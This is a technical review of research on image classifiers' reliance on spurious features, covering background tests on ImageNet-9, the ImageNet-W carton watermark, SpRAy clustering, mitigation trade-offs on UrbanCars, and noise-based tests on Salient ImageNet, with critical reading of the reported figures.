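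The other explanation for the gap was the amount of training data. They trained on subsets of different sizes, the largest 16 times the smallest, and the gap hardly changed. In their full results, however, the gap was smaller with more data. It was 20.2 points for the ResNet-50 trained on the Original photographs and 14.3 for the one trained on IN-9L, which is four times as large. IN-9L also includes photographs that the filters had excluded, so the additional data may not be the reason, but it seems too early to rule it out.

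Adversarial training did not reduce the gap either. This is mildly reassuring about Singla and Feizi's detection method, since the robust models it relies on evidently still use backgrounds.

None of these experiments included the 630 ImageNet classes outside the nine groups. The authors mention training data from other classes as a possible cause and leave the question open.

### Background changes in self-supervised learning

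*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021) uses ImageNet-9 to test networks that learn without labels. Each network receives two altered copies of one photograph, such as two different crops, and learns to represent them similarly. The copies usually share a background, so if the photograph shows a dog on grass, the network can match them by the grass alone.

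Three ways of preventing this were tested. The first two replaced backgrounds with plain grey or with tiled backgrounds from other photographs. The third, background swaps, only works with methods such as MoCo-v2, which also train the network to represent different photographs differently. It adds a picture with the same background as the dog photograph but with part of a random image where the dog was. The network has to treat this picture as different, so it is penalised for matching by background. A separate program, also trained without human labels, found the objects.

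After this training, the authors fitted an ordinary classifier on the networks' features, using unaltered photographs. BYOL and SwAV in the table are two other self-supervised methods. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 81.8% | 70.7% | 11.1 |
| MoCo-v2 with background swaps | 87.9% | 84.1% | 3.8 |
| BYOL | 86.2% | 79.6% | 6.6 |
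| BYOL with random backgrounds | 90.1% | 85.5% | 4.6 |
| SwAV | 82.2% | 71.3% | 10.9 |
| SwAV with random backgrounds | 86.3% | 77.0% | 9.3 |
| Ordinary training with labels | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |

MoCo-v2's accuracy improved by 13.4 points on Mixed-Rand and by 6.1 on Mixed-Same. The networks had trained on pasted images much like those in the test, so familiarity with such images may explain the gains. The background gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the two test sets, largely cancels this advantage because both sets contain pasted objects. MoCo-v2's gap fell by 7.3 points, which is good evidence that training with swapped backgrounds reduced its reliance on backgrounds. The evidence for SwAV is weaker, since its gap fell by only 1.6 points.

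The last row describes an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its gap is 7.3 points, while the similar network that Xiao and colleagues tested had a gap of 6.0. Since two ordinary networks of the same design can differ by more than a point, a difference of that size between training methods is weak evidence that the methods themselves caused it.

Background swaps also raised MoCo-v2's accuracy on ImageNet from 67.7% to 69.5%. Altered backgrounds barely helped networks trained with labels, whose accuracy rose from 76.4% to 76.6% at best. Ryali and colleagues suspect that backgrounds do the most harm when a network learns by comparing images.

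Ignoring backgrounds lowers accuracy when the task depends on them. On Places-205, where the task is to recognise the scene, background swaps lowered MoCo-v2's accuracy from 28.7% to 25.8%, and grey backgrounds lowered BYOL's from 44.5% to 40.0%.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on backgrounds may still have learned to recognise the object. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a standard ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds had learned to recognise the birds well but gave the background too much weight. It scored 73.8% on the worst combination of bird and background. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same network scored 93.7% on the worse of the two kinds of bird, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start.

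Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes only those weights. In the score formula for a ResNet-50, it leaves the activations a₁ to a₂₀₄₈ unchanged and learns new values for the w's and b. This takes minutes on one graphics processor, but it requires a small set of pictures in which the background no longer predicts the class. On Waterbirds, DFR raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

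Mixed-Rand provides such pictures for ImageNet's backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and gave it a new last layer for the nine classes. They trained this layer on the Original photographs as a baseline, on the Mixed-Rand training pictures, or on both. The baseline scored 92% on cut-outs against black and 86% on Mixed-Rand, so random backgrounds still lowered accuracy somewhat. Training the layer on Mixed-Rand pictures improved both results, as well as accuracy on objects pasted onto paintings. Training it on both kinds of picture reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs only slightly.

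The comparison leaves out Mixed-Same, so it gives no background gap. All three tests on which the method clearly helped use cut-out objects, and the new layer had trained on cut-out objects, so some of the gain could come from handling their rough edges better. The paper also reports results on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions that involves no pasting. The method helped only a little there, and only with all 45,000 training pictures. That result doesn't show whether rough edges explain the gain, because backgrounds are not the main difficulty in ImageNet-R.

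They tried the same approach on texture, with less success. Retraining the last layer on Stylized-ImageNet raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81% from training the whole network on those pictures, so reweighting existing features evidently has limits. They also found that the network Geirhos and colleagues trained in their 2018 texture work, on both stylized and ordinary pictures and then again on ImageNet, has a shape bias of only 20.5%. A higher shape bias therefore cannot explain that network's slightly better accuracy.

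### ImageNetBG

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turned ImageNet-9 into ImageNetBG, a benchmark for mitigation methods. Networks train on 183,006 ordinary photographs from IN-9L and are tested on the 4,050 Mixed-Rand pictures. The study compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including ImageNetBG. For Waterbirds, people report accuracy for each combination of object and background, but the backgrounds in ImageNetBG have no labels, so the paper reports the lowest accuracy among the nine classes.

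Standard training scored 76.8%. Yang and colleagues could run 17 other methods without background labels. The best reached 78.2%, which is about six more correct pictures than standard training in a class of 450, and the worst scored 70.1%. They conclude from this and two other datasets that current methods make no progress when the test set contains surroundings or subtypes missing from training.

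ImageNetBG gives that conclusion only modest support, because many of the methods can only rebalance the classes when they have no background labels, and the nine classes are already the same size. Three reweighting methods were therefore in effect standard training, and they got exactly the same result, 76.8% with the same standard deviation.

DFR scored 74.4% here, below standard training, even though it was the best method on Waterbirds in the same study, with 89.0% against 69.1% for standard training. The difference probably comes from the validation data on which Yang and colleagues retrain the last layer. The Waterbirds validation set has an even split of backgrounds, so retraining on it breaks the correlation even without background labels. ImageNetBG's validation pictures are presumably ordinary photographs, in which fish are still in water. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained on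 Mixed-Rand pictures instead, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The study also classifies ImageNetBG under unseen backgrounds rather than spurious correlations. This is debatable, because scenes like the lawns and ponds in Mixed-Rand appear throughout the training photographs behind other classes, which fits the usual meaning of a spurious correlation quite well.

### Can the results be compared?

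All four studies report results on Mixed-Rand, but their networks were prepared differently. For each study, the table shows a ResNet-50 that had no special treatment for backgrounds.

| Study | Training | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | ImageNet | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | IN-9L only | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Ryali and colleagues | ImageNet | 78.9% | 7.3 |
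| Kirichenko and colleagues | ImageNet, then a new last layer for nine classes | 86% | none reported |
| Yang and colleagues | ImageNet, then training on IN-9L | 76.8% (worst class) | none reported |

The network that scored 86% did about ten points better than Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, even though its last layer was trained on ordinary photographs with no attempt to reduce its reliance on backgrounds. The obvious difference is that it chose among nine classes instead of 1,000. An ImageNet classifier can label a photograph of a dog on a lakeshore "lakeside", which is one of the 1,000 classes but not one of the nine.

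Ryali and colleagues' BYOL network scored 5.4% on backgrounds with a black rectangle, about half the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes, so many of its answers probably fell outside the nine groups. Background-only scores for 1,000-class networks therefore shouldn't be compared with that 11%.

This also bears on why the gaps are smaller. When both networks can give only nine answers, the one with ImageNet features scores 86% on Mixed-Rand and the one trained only on IN-9L scores 75.6%. Training on all 1,000 classes does seem to produce features that cope better with a strange background. We would need a Mixed-Same score to tell whether these features are better at ignoring backgrounds or just better at recognising badly cut-out objects.

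### Newer cut-and-paste tests

Researchers were still building tests from cut-out objects in 2025 and 2026. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places objects on black, white or random-noise backgrounds to measure how well networks recognise them without a scene. Using three backgrounds is a sensible precaution because a blank area isn't necessarily neutral. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a network trained on handwritten digits, which may treat empty space as evidence of a 1 because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

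*ImageNet-BG* (2025) is a separate dataset from Yang and colleagues' ImageNetBG, despite the similar name. It has 434,121 images, including the unaltered ones, and is meant mainly for testing. Its folders group the images by quality, type of background, individual background and class, so researchers can exclude low-quality images and compute accuracy for, say, each class on a beach. ImageNetBG does not allow this.

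## Watermarks in ImageNet and the ImageNet-W test

Many of ImageNet's training photographs for the class "carton" (cardboard boxes) have a watermark, a line of Chinese writing, across the middle, and classifiers use it. Researchers suspected textures and backgrounds before they built tests for them, but few would have thought to suspect this watermark. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a detection method that sorts heatmaps into groups, had found it by 2020. A later test set, ImageNet-W, adds similar writing to every validation photograph to measure how much a classifier depends on it.

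### How SpRAy works

SpRAy's developers call the behaviour they look for "Clever Hans", after a horse that people in Berlin believed could do arithmetic until a 1907 investigation found that it was reading the examiner's body language. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists several such classifiers, including one that recognised horses by a copyright notice and one that associated dumbbells with the arm lifting them.

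A heatmap explains one prediction, and nobody can study heatmaps for more than a million photographs. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended an earlier version of SpRAy so that it could cope with ImageNet. For each class, the procedure is:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph. The method they use divides the class score among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share.
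2. Compare the heatmaps with one another and link each one to its most similar neighbours.
3. Turn each heatmap into a point, placed so that closely linked heatmaps lie near each other, and divide the points into clusters.
4. Calculate a separability score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. Average it over several numbers of clusters.
5. Rank the classes by this score and have a person look at the photographs in the most isolated clusters.

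Most cartons are photographed from different angles and distances, so their heatmaps should vary considerably. If the network responds to the watermark text across the middle of the image, the heatmaps of the watermarked photographs should all highlight the same strip and form a tight cluster.

Searching activations alone can miss such a feature. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on 25% of the airplane pictures in another dataset and searched the network's activations for outliers. The search detected the patched pictures barely better than chance, with an AUC just above 0.5, because a patched airplane's activations still resemble those of other airplanes. When the patch was instead on pictures from other classes mislabelled as airplanes, the search detected them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

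### What SpRAy found in ImageNet

Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Several of the clusters they inspected had an obvious common element:

| Class | What the photographs in a cluster shared |
|---|---|
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, or a watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right |
| Garbage truck | the same watermark in the bottom left corner |
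| Mountain bike | a grey border and a watermark |
| Laptop | one computer-drawn laptop lid, always from the same angle |
| Stole | mannequin heads, or rounded picture corners |
| Swimming trunks | men's upper bodies |

They checked the ranking by judging 103 classes by eye: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. The score separated classes with a suspicious feature from those without one well among the top 20, but little better than chance in the other two groups. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a class with a low score may still have a suspicious feature.

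SpRAy can also miss a feature that matters. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers coloured 20% of the examples of one digit and trained a network on them along with the other digits. When the coloured digit was 8, the network often mistook other digits in that colour for an 8, but the clusters did not show this. SpRAy can also single out harmless clusters. The two most isolated clusters for "swimming trunks" contained suitable photographs of swimming trunks, and the cluster of upper bodies came third.

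### Did the network use these features?

Anders and colleagues added a feature to every validation photograph in 100 classes and measured how much accuracy fell. They compared an ordinary network with one they had trained further on pictures from all classes with the feature added, a method they call A-ClArC. If the feature appears in every class, it no longer helps to identify any one of them.

The Chinese characters from the carton photographs lowered the ordinary network's accuracy clearly more than the retrained network's. The garbage truck watermark hardly affected either network, although the heatmaps had highlighted it. The Latin watermark also had little effect on either. It is small, sits in a corner that training often crops away, and appears in many classes. So a cluster of similar heatmaps is not enough to show that a feature strongly influences predictions.

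The largest loss came from adding the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle. This is weak evidence of a spurious feature, because the cuts are what make a picture a jigsaw puzzle. Under Singla and Feizi's definition, the cuts are a core feature, at least when they are part of the puzzle itself.

A mannequin head is harder to add because its position and pose vary. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated photographs of stoles with mannequin heads from those without, then shifted the activations of every test photograph in that direction. Scores were scaled so that the largest in each picture was 1 or −1. At one middle layer, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, while the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53.

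A second method, P-ClArC, removes variation along that direction without retraining, and it brought the scores back to 0.87 and 0.11. That recovery was almost guaranteed, because the correction removes what the test had just added. Such a direction may also represent more than the intended feature. For example, the photographs of stoles with rounded corners all show the same person in the same blue stole, so a direction learned from them represents both the corners and the garment.

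### Making ImageNet-W

Anders and colleagues described the carton watermark in the December 2020 version of their paper, but *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a new finding. Li, Evtimov and colleagues' contribution was to measure the watermark's effect on many models. They suspect that the correlation comes from the web itself, because the watermark text names carton factories or people to contact there.

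None of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of cartons has the watermark. A ResNet-50 classifies 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes. Unlike the feeder in the hummingbird example, the watermark is missing from the ordinary test set, so a model that relies on it should already lose some accuracy there. But the low score alone isn't enough to identify the cause, since cartons may also be hard to recognise.

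For ImageNet-W, Li and colleagues wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, in half-transparent white, across the middle of all 50,000 validation photographs. The six characters are each 36 pixels high on a picture 224 pixels wide, so the line stretches almost from edge to edge. They report two numbers:

ImageNet-W gap = accuracy on the original photographs − accuracy with the mark

carton gap = accuracy on cartons with the mark − accuracy on cartons without it

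Adding the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, a gap of 26.7 points (reported in the paper as −26.7). Accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, meaning the network classified 20 more of the 50 carton photographs correctly. The network also labelled a watermarked picture of a hen "carton". Since the picture contained no carton, the watermark meets the definition of a harmful spurious feature.

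### Results by model and training data

The last column of the table shows how much the average probability of "carton" rose across all 50,000 photographs. ViTs are vision transformers, a newer type of network than ResNets. SEER and SWAG are models pre-trained on Instagram pictures and then trained further on ImageNet. LAION is a public collection of captioned web images.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Rise in "carton" probability |
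|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 26.7 | 40 | 7.56 |
| RegNet | ImageNet | 14.1 | 32 | 3.74 |
| RegNet (SEER) | 1 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 6.5 | 18 | 0.56 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 8.7 | 34 | 1.20 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 6.2 | 34 | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14 (SWAG) | 3.6 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 3.1 | 18 | 0.35 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's image–caption data | 4.4 | 12 | 0.01 |
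| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million images | 4.9 | 12 | 0.03 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion images | 3.6 | 16 | 0.03 |

Every model in the study lost accuracy overall but became more accurate on cartons. Models trained on more data usually had smaller gaps, but architecture also mattered. ViT-B/32 is about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs. It lost only a third as much accuracy as ResNet-50, but its carton gap was almost as large.

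CLIP's results matter because CLIP was never trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, which could explain why CLIP models trained on it have a carton gap. A 12-point gap is only six photographs, but the average probability of "carton" on the carton photographs gives some further evidence of an effect. Adding the watermark raised it by 13.8 and 12.0 points for the two LAION models in the table, but by only 1.8 points for the CLIP model trained on OpenAI's data, so the evidence for that model is weak.

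They repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs with the same classes but only ten images of cartons. With the watermark added, the larger LAION model got three more of them right, and the other two CLIP models did not improve.

### Is the mark a carton cue or an obstruction?

A line of text across the middle of a photograph also covers part of the object. The ImageNet-W gap therefore includes both photographs that a network now classifies as "carton" and photographs it misclassifies because the object is partly hidden.

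For CLIP, the second group must be much larger. If the OpenAI-trained model had classified all of the 4.4% of photographs it lost as "carton", each with a probability of just 10%, the average probability of "carton" would have risen by 0.44 points, but it rose by only 0.01. We can therefore learn almost nothing about cartons from the 4.4-point gap. ResNet-50's rise of 7.56 points is much larger, though we can't tell from it how many of the lost photographs were classified as "carton".

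Li and colleagues also tried other texts on ResNet-50, which provide a rough control:

| Text | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times, in Chinese | 26.6 | 40 |
| "Shortcut" twice, in Korean | 12.3 | 34 |
| "Shortcut" in Arabic | 7.8 | 4 |
| "Shortcut" in English | 6.4 | 8 |
| "One two three four five six" in Chinese | 6.1 | 22 |
| The letters a to l | 5.5 | 4 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | 2.7 | 18 |

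The letters a to l lowered accuracy by 5.5 points but added only two correctly classified cartons, so most of that loss probably comes from the text covering part of the image. The simple Chinese numerals lowered accuracy about as much but added eleven. The table supports the claim that the text doesn't have to match the writing in the training photographs but has more effect if it looks similar. This is narrower than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the presence of a watermark matters and its content doesn't. They chose the text for ImageNet-W partly because it produced the largest gaps, so the headline figure is the worst of seven results.

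The carton gap is the better measure of reliance on the watermark. Covering part of a carton should make it harder to recognise, so a gain in accuracy is difficult to explain in any other way. However, the gap is measured on only 50 photographs from one class.

Neither gap measures how often the watermark causes mistakes in practice, because few photographs of hens have Chinese writing across them. The method also works only for features that someone can paste on convincingly, such as a border or a watermark. It is hard to do this with a man's upper body behind a pair of swimming trunks.

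### Does reducing one spurious feature strengthen another?

The title of Li and colleagues' paper refers to the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up. They argue that methods for reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature often increase its reliance on another. Their clearest evidence comes from UrbanCars, an artificial dataset built with two spurious features.

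The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car stands on an urban or rural background, with an object beside it such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the 8,000 training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The two vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither matches in 0.25% (20 pictures). The test set contains all combinations in equal numbers.

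Among the mitigation methods in the table, Group DRO uses group labels to train the network to do well on its worst group. Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. The first column of numbers is accuracy at the training proportions, and the others show how many points a network loses when one or both features don't match the car.

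| Training | Accuracy | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both features labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for one pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
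| Just Train Twice, first network trained for two passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

With only the backgrounds labelled, Group DRO reduced the accuracy drop caused by a mismatched background from 15.3 points to 4.2, but more than doubled the drop caused by a mismatched object. Labelling only the objects had the reverse effect. These figures are averages over six runs.

Just Train Twice's results depend on what the first network learns first. After one pass through the data, a standard network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%, so its mistakes were mostly on images with unusual backgrounds. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%, and Just Train Twice mainly reduced reliance on the object.

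The trade is less bad than it sounds because, in all of these rows, mitigation improved accuracy in the hardest case, when both features were mismatched. The networks depended more on the remaining feature, but they had also become better at recognising cars.

### The evidence from ImageNet

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, using ordinary photographs and one kind of altered picture. They measured reliance on texture by the drop in accuracy on stylized photographs, and reliance on backgrounds by ImageNet-9's background gap.

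| Pictures added in retraining | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Lost on stylized photographs | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Stylized photographs | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Retraining on stylized photographs or swapped backgrounds reduced reliance on the feature each was meant to address, but the carton gap rose from 30 to 36. A plausible reason is that style transfer keeps outlines, so the characters remain legible and sometimes stand out more, while a background swap leaves in place the watermark, which lies on top of the carton.

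Still, the rise in the carton gap from 30 to 36 comes from only three photographs. Retraining the last layer on ordinary photographs, without any mitigation, had changed the gap by more, from 40 to 30. The changes in the background gap are also smaller than the difference between the two ordinary ResNet-50s in the ImageNet-9 studies, which was more than a point. The ImageNet figures are fairly good evidence that fixing one feature leaves the others in place, but weak evidence that it makes the others worse.

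Training the whole network produced bigger differences. The carton gap was 52 for the ResNet-50 trained only on stylized photographs and 40 for the standard network, and the background gaps were 7.8 and 5.5. The stylized-trained network was also far less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the two networks differ in more than their use of texture.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces that people can barely see, such as those left by JPEG compression or a particular camera. Reducing networks' sensitivity to compression also reduced their sensitivity to other traces, which the researchers say contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that mitigating one shortcut can amplify others. The two results may be compatible. Compression and resizing both alter fine pixel detail, so a network that stops using such detail becomes less sensitive to both, whereas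 shortcuts such as a fire hydrant and a city street have little in common visually.

That explanation is untested. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on mitigating several spurious features at once, describes the effect of their interactions as unknown. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) starts from the premise that no theory explains when mitigation backfires.

### The last-layer ensemble

Li and colleagues' own mitigation method, Last Layer Ensemble, keeps the fixes apart. On ImageNet, one shared network feeds four separate last layers, trained on ordinary, stylized, background-swapped and watermarked photographs. A further layer estimates which kind of picture it has received, and its probabilities set the weight of each last layer's score:

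score of class k = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + p₄s₄

If an image's estimated probability of being watermarked is 90%, the layer trained on watermarks largely determines the prediction. With a ResNet-50, the method lowered the ImageNet-W gap from 25.4 to 6.2, the carton gap from 30 to 10 and the background gap from 5.2 to 3.8, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. On UrbanCars, it reduced the accuracy loss when both features were mismatched from 69.2 points to 5.9.

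These tests favour the method because the training edits closely resemble the test edits. The training watermarks, for instance, used random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. No training edit matches the drawings and sculptures in ImageNet-R, where the accuracy loss fell only from 56.2 points to 54.9. Simply averaging the four last layers left the carton gap at 36, so the method depends heavily on identifying the edit in each image.

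The gains on cartons also varied between networks. The ensemble cut the carton gap from 24 to 6 in the smallest of three sizes of the self-supervised model MAE and from 22 to 12 in the middle one, but only from 30 to 28 in the largest. The method also requires someone to name the spurious features before training, so it can't address any that nobody has found.

### Using SpRAy to supply group labels

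Detection could fill that gap if its clusters were reliable enough to serve as group labels. Delzer and Bender tested this in their 2026 reproducibility study. They used synthetic and real-world image datasets, each in two versions, with the spurious feature distributed either symmetrically or asymmetrically across the classes. They kept the training sets small and the correlations very strong, and left the correlation in the validation data too, as they would expect in a field such as medical imaging.

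They computed heatmaps, clustered them with SpRAy and gave every picture in a cluster the same group label. Four of their five mitigation methods need group labels: Group DRO, deep feature reweighting (DFR), P-ClArC, and RR-ClArC, which penalises a network during training for sensitivity to the spurious feature. They ran each of these four methods once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's, so that any difference would reflect the quality of the labels.

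SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. Delzer and Bender regard this as a serious obstacle because the only broadly suitable alternative they know of is labelling by hand. The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, was the most consistent in their study. It adds pictures altered just enough to change the network's output and needs no group labels. When a group was small, the validation data also contained too few of its pictures for the researchers to choose a method's settings reliably.

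Both of SpRAy's difficulties are consistent with how it works. A few pictures may not form their own cluster, and a feature that changes position or shape produces heatmaps with little in common. The carton watermark is unusually easy for SpRAy to find because it appears in many photographs, always in about the same place.

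## Noise on core and spurious regions in Salient ImageNet

The water around a duck has no fixed shape or position, unlike a watermark pasted onto a photograph, so a test of reliance on water has to find the water in each picture. Singla and Feizi built Salient ImageNet for such tests, using 52,521 ImageNet photographs with masks that mark parts of the object and things that merely accompany it. To measure how much a classifier uses a marked region, they add random noise to it and count how many photographs the classifier then gets wrong.

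### Five neural features per class

The masks come from an adversarially robust ResNet-50. It has too many neural features for people to inspect them all for every class, so Singla and Feizi rank them by importance. For class i, they take the training photographs that the network assigns to that class, average the activation of neural feature j over them, and multiply by the weight that connects j to i:

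importance of feature j for class i = mean activation of j × weight of j for class i

A neural feature's importance for a class is the average amount it adds to the class score, which is its mean activation multiplied by its weight. The mean is taken over the images that the network assigns to that class. Suppose that, over the photographs the network labels "hummingbird", a feature for long bills has a mean activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.9. Its importance is 1.35. A feeder feature with a mean of 1.2 and a weight of 0.8 has an importance of 0.96. A feature for green leaves has a higher mean activation of 3, but its weight is only 0.1, so its importance is 0.3. People then inspect the five most important features for each class.

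An earlier method, Barlow, looked for features linked to a network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi point out that it misses spurious features that help the network answer correctly, such as water in a dataset where every duck is swimming.

Averaging can also keep a feature that dominates a small share of predictions out of the top five. If the feeder appears in one hummingbird photograph in ten, with an activation of 3 there and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.3 and its importance is 0.24, less than that of the leaves. The study found spurious features at all five ranks, with more at the fourth and fifth, so a thorough search would probably need to go further down the list.

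### Core or spurious?

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each neural feature. They saw the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of those photographs, and copies altered to raise the activation further. They also saw the definition of the class and three example pictures. Each worker decided whether the heatmaps highlighted part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as spurious if a majority chose either a separate object or the background.

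Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Under this definition, workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because people can still recognise a dog when its limbs are missing. The final version of the question asked workers whether the feature was part of the object.

Workers also had to give reasons. They used "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", which referred to the altered copies, only 29 times. The instructions had told them to use the altered copies only when a heatmap was unclear. The labels are therefore based mostly on heatmaps, which can cover two things at once, as in the cougar and wires example.

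The study covered 232 classes, which Singla and Feizi chose because a standard or a robust ResNet-50 did especially well or badly on them. The workers judged five features per class, 1,160 in total, and called 1,000 of them core and 160 spurious. The spurious features belonged to 93 classes, and in three of these all five features were spurious.

Each feature's label was based on five photographs, so Singla and Feizi checked whether it held for more. For each feature, they took the 65 training photographs in the class that activated it most, about 5% of the class. They asked workers whether the heatmaps for the top five and bottom five of these 65 showed the same thing. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, a majority said yes. This check covers only ten of the 65 photographs, but it includes the five with the weakest activations, where a mismatch is most likely.

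The procedure can only find features that appear in a particular part of the image. Singla and Feizi say it may miss signals such as a person's gender or race, which a heatmap can't isolate.

### The noise formula

The mask for a feature is the network's map of where that feature responds, enlarged to the size of the photograph and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The noisy picture is:

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

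Here x is the photograph, m is the mask, and z is noise drawn separately for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each noise value by the mask value at the same position, and σ sets the overall strength of the noise. With σ = 0.25, a pixel with mask value 1 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, a pixel with mask value 0.4 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a pixel with mask value 0 does not change.

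Singla and Feizi added noise to the region rather than blacking it out because ImageNet classifiers have not been trained on blacked-out images, and the blacked-out area itself might cause a misclassification. At σ = 0.25, people can still see what was in the region, which also makes the test less sensitive to slightly misplaced masks.

Two scores summarise the results. Core accuracy is accuracy with noise on the *spurious* regions, which leaves the core intact. Spurious accuracy is accuracy with noise on the *core* regions. Both scores are averages over classes. A classifier that recognises the object itself should have a high core accuracy and a low spurious accuracy. If a photograph has several masks of one kind, they are combined by taking the highest value at each pixel.

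Singla and Feizi acknowledge that core accuracy is incomplete. Undiscovered spurious features receive no noise, so a classifier can still use them.

### The drake and the average

Their most striking example is "drake", the class for male ducks. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 95.4% of the drake photographs correctly. Workers judged three of the five neural features to be core, including one for the bird's head, and two to be spurious, including one for water. For each feature, Singla and Feizi added noise to only that feature's region in its 65 photographs. Noise on a spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points (27 of the 65 photographs), while noise on a core region lowered it by at most 4.6 points (three photographs).

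They conclude that the network relies mostly on spurious features for this class. Judging by the numbers, water does seem to matter a great deal, but the duck may matter more than this test can detect. Noise on the head leaves the body and wings intact, and the network may recognise the bird from those. The water usually forms one large region, so noise there leaves no intact part for the network to use instead. A fair comparison would add noise to every part of the duck at once.

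Drake was also one of the more extreme cases. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. A class counts if any pair of features shows this gap, even if other pairs show the opposite.

Singla and Feizi computed both scores for four ordinary networks: ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2 and two sizes of EfficientNet. At every noise level, average accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the noise was on core or spurious regions. They took this as evidence that the networks don't distinguish between the two. Neuhaus and colleagues cite the same result as a weakness of the test, which was meant to separate core from spurious features but found no significant difference between them.

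Neither interpretation is reliable, because the two averages come from different photographs. Core accuracy uses photographs with a spurious mask, which exist for only 93 classes, while spurious accuracy uses photographs with a core mask. The averages also hide large differences between classes. Without noise, ResNet-50 classified all the ostrich and triumphal arch photographs correctly. With very strong noise on the spurious regions (σ = 2), it classified about 40% of the arches correctly but almost none of the ostriches.

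### Do both regions get the same amount of noise?

At the same σ, a lake receives more total noise than a duck's head because its mask covers more pixels. For the water-type features of the drake photographs, the total change to the picture was 47 and 55 on the paper's scale, compared with 29 to 37 for the core features.

Singla and Feizi checked this on 15 of the 34 classes by raising σ on the core region until the total noise was about the same. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in points, for seven of these classes. The drake row compares the most damaging core region with the most damaging spurious one.

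| Class | Core region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, matched total noise | Spurious region, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 1.5 | 3.1 | 46.2 |
| Drake | 4.6 | 16.9 | 46.2 |
| Ostrich | 0.0 | 6.2 | 20.0 |
| Bulbul | 4.6 | 29.2 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |
| Coucal | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |

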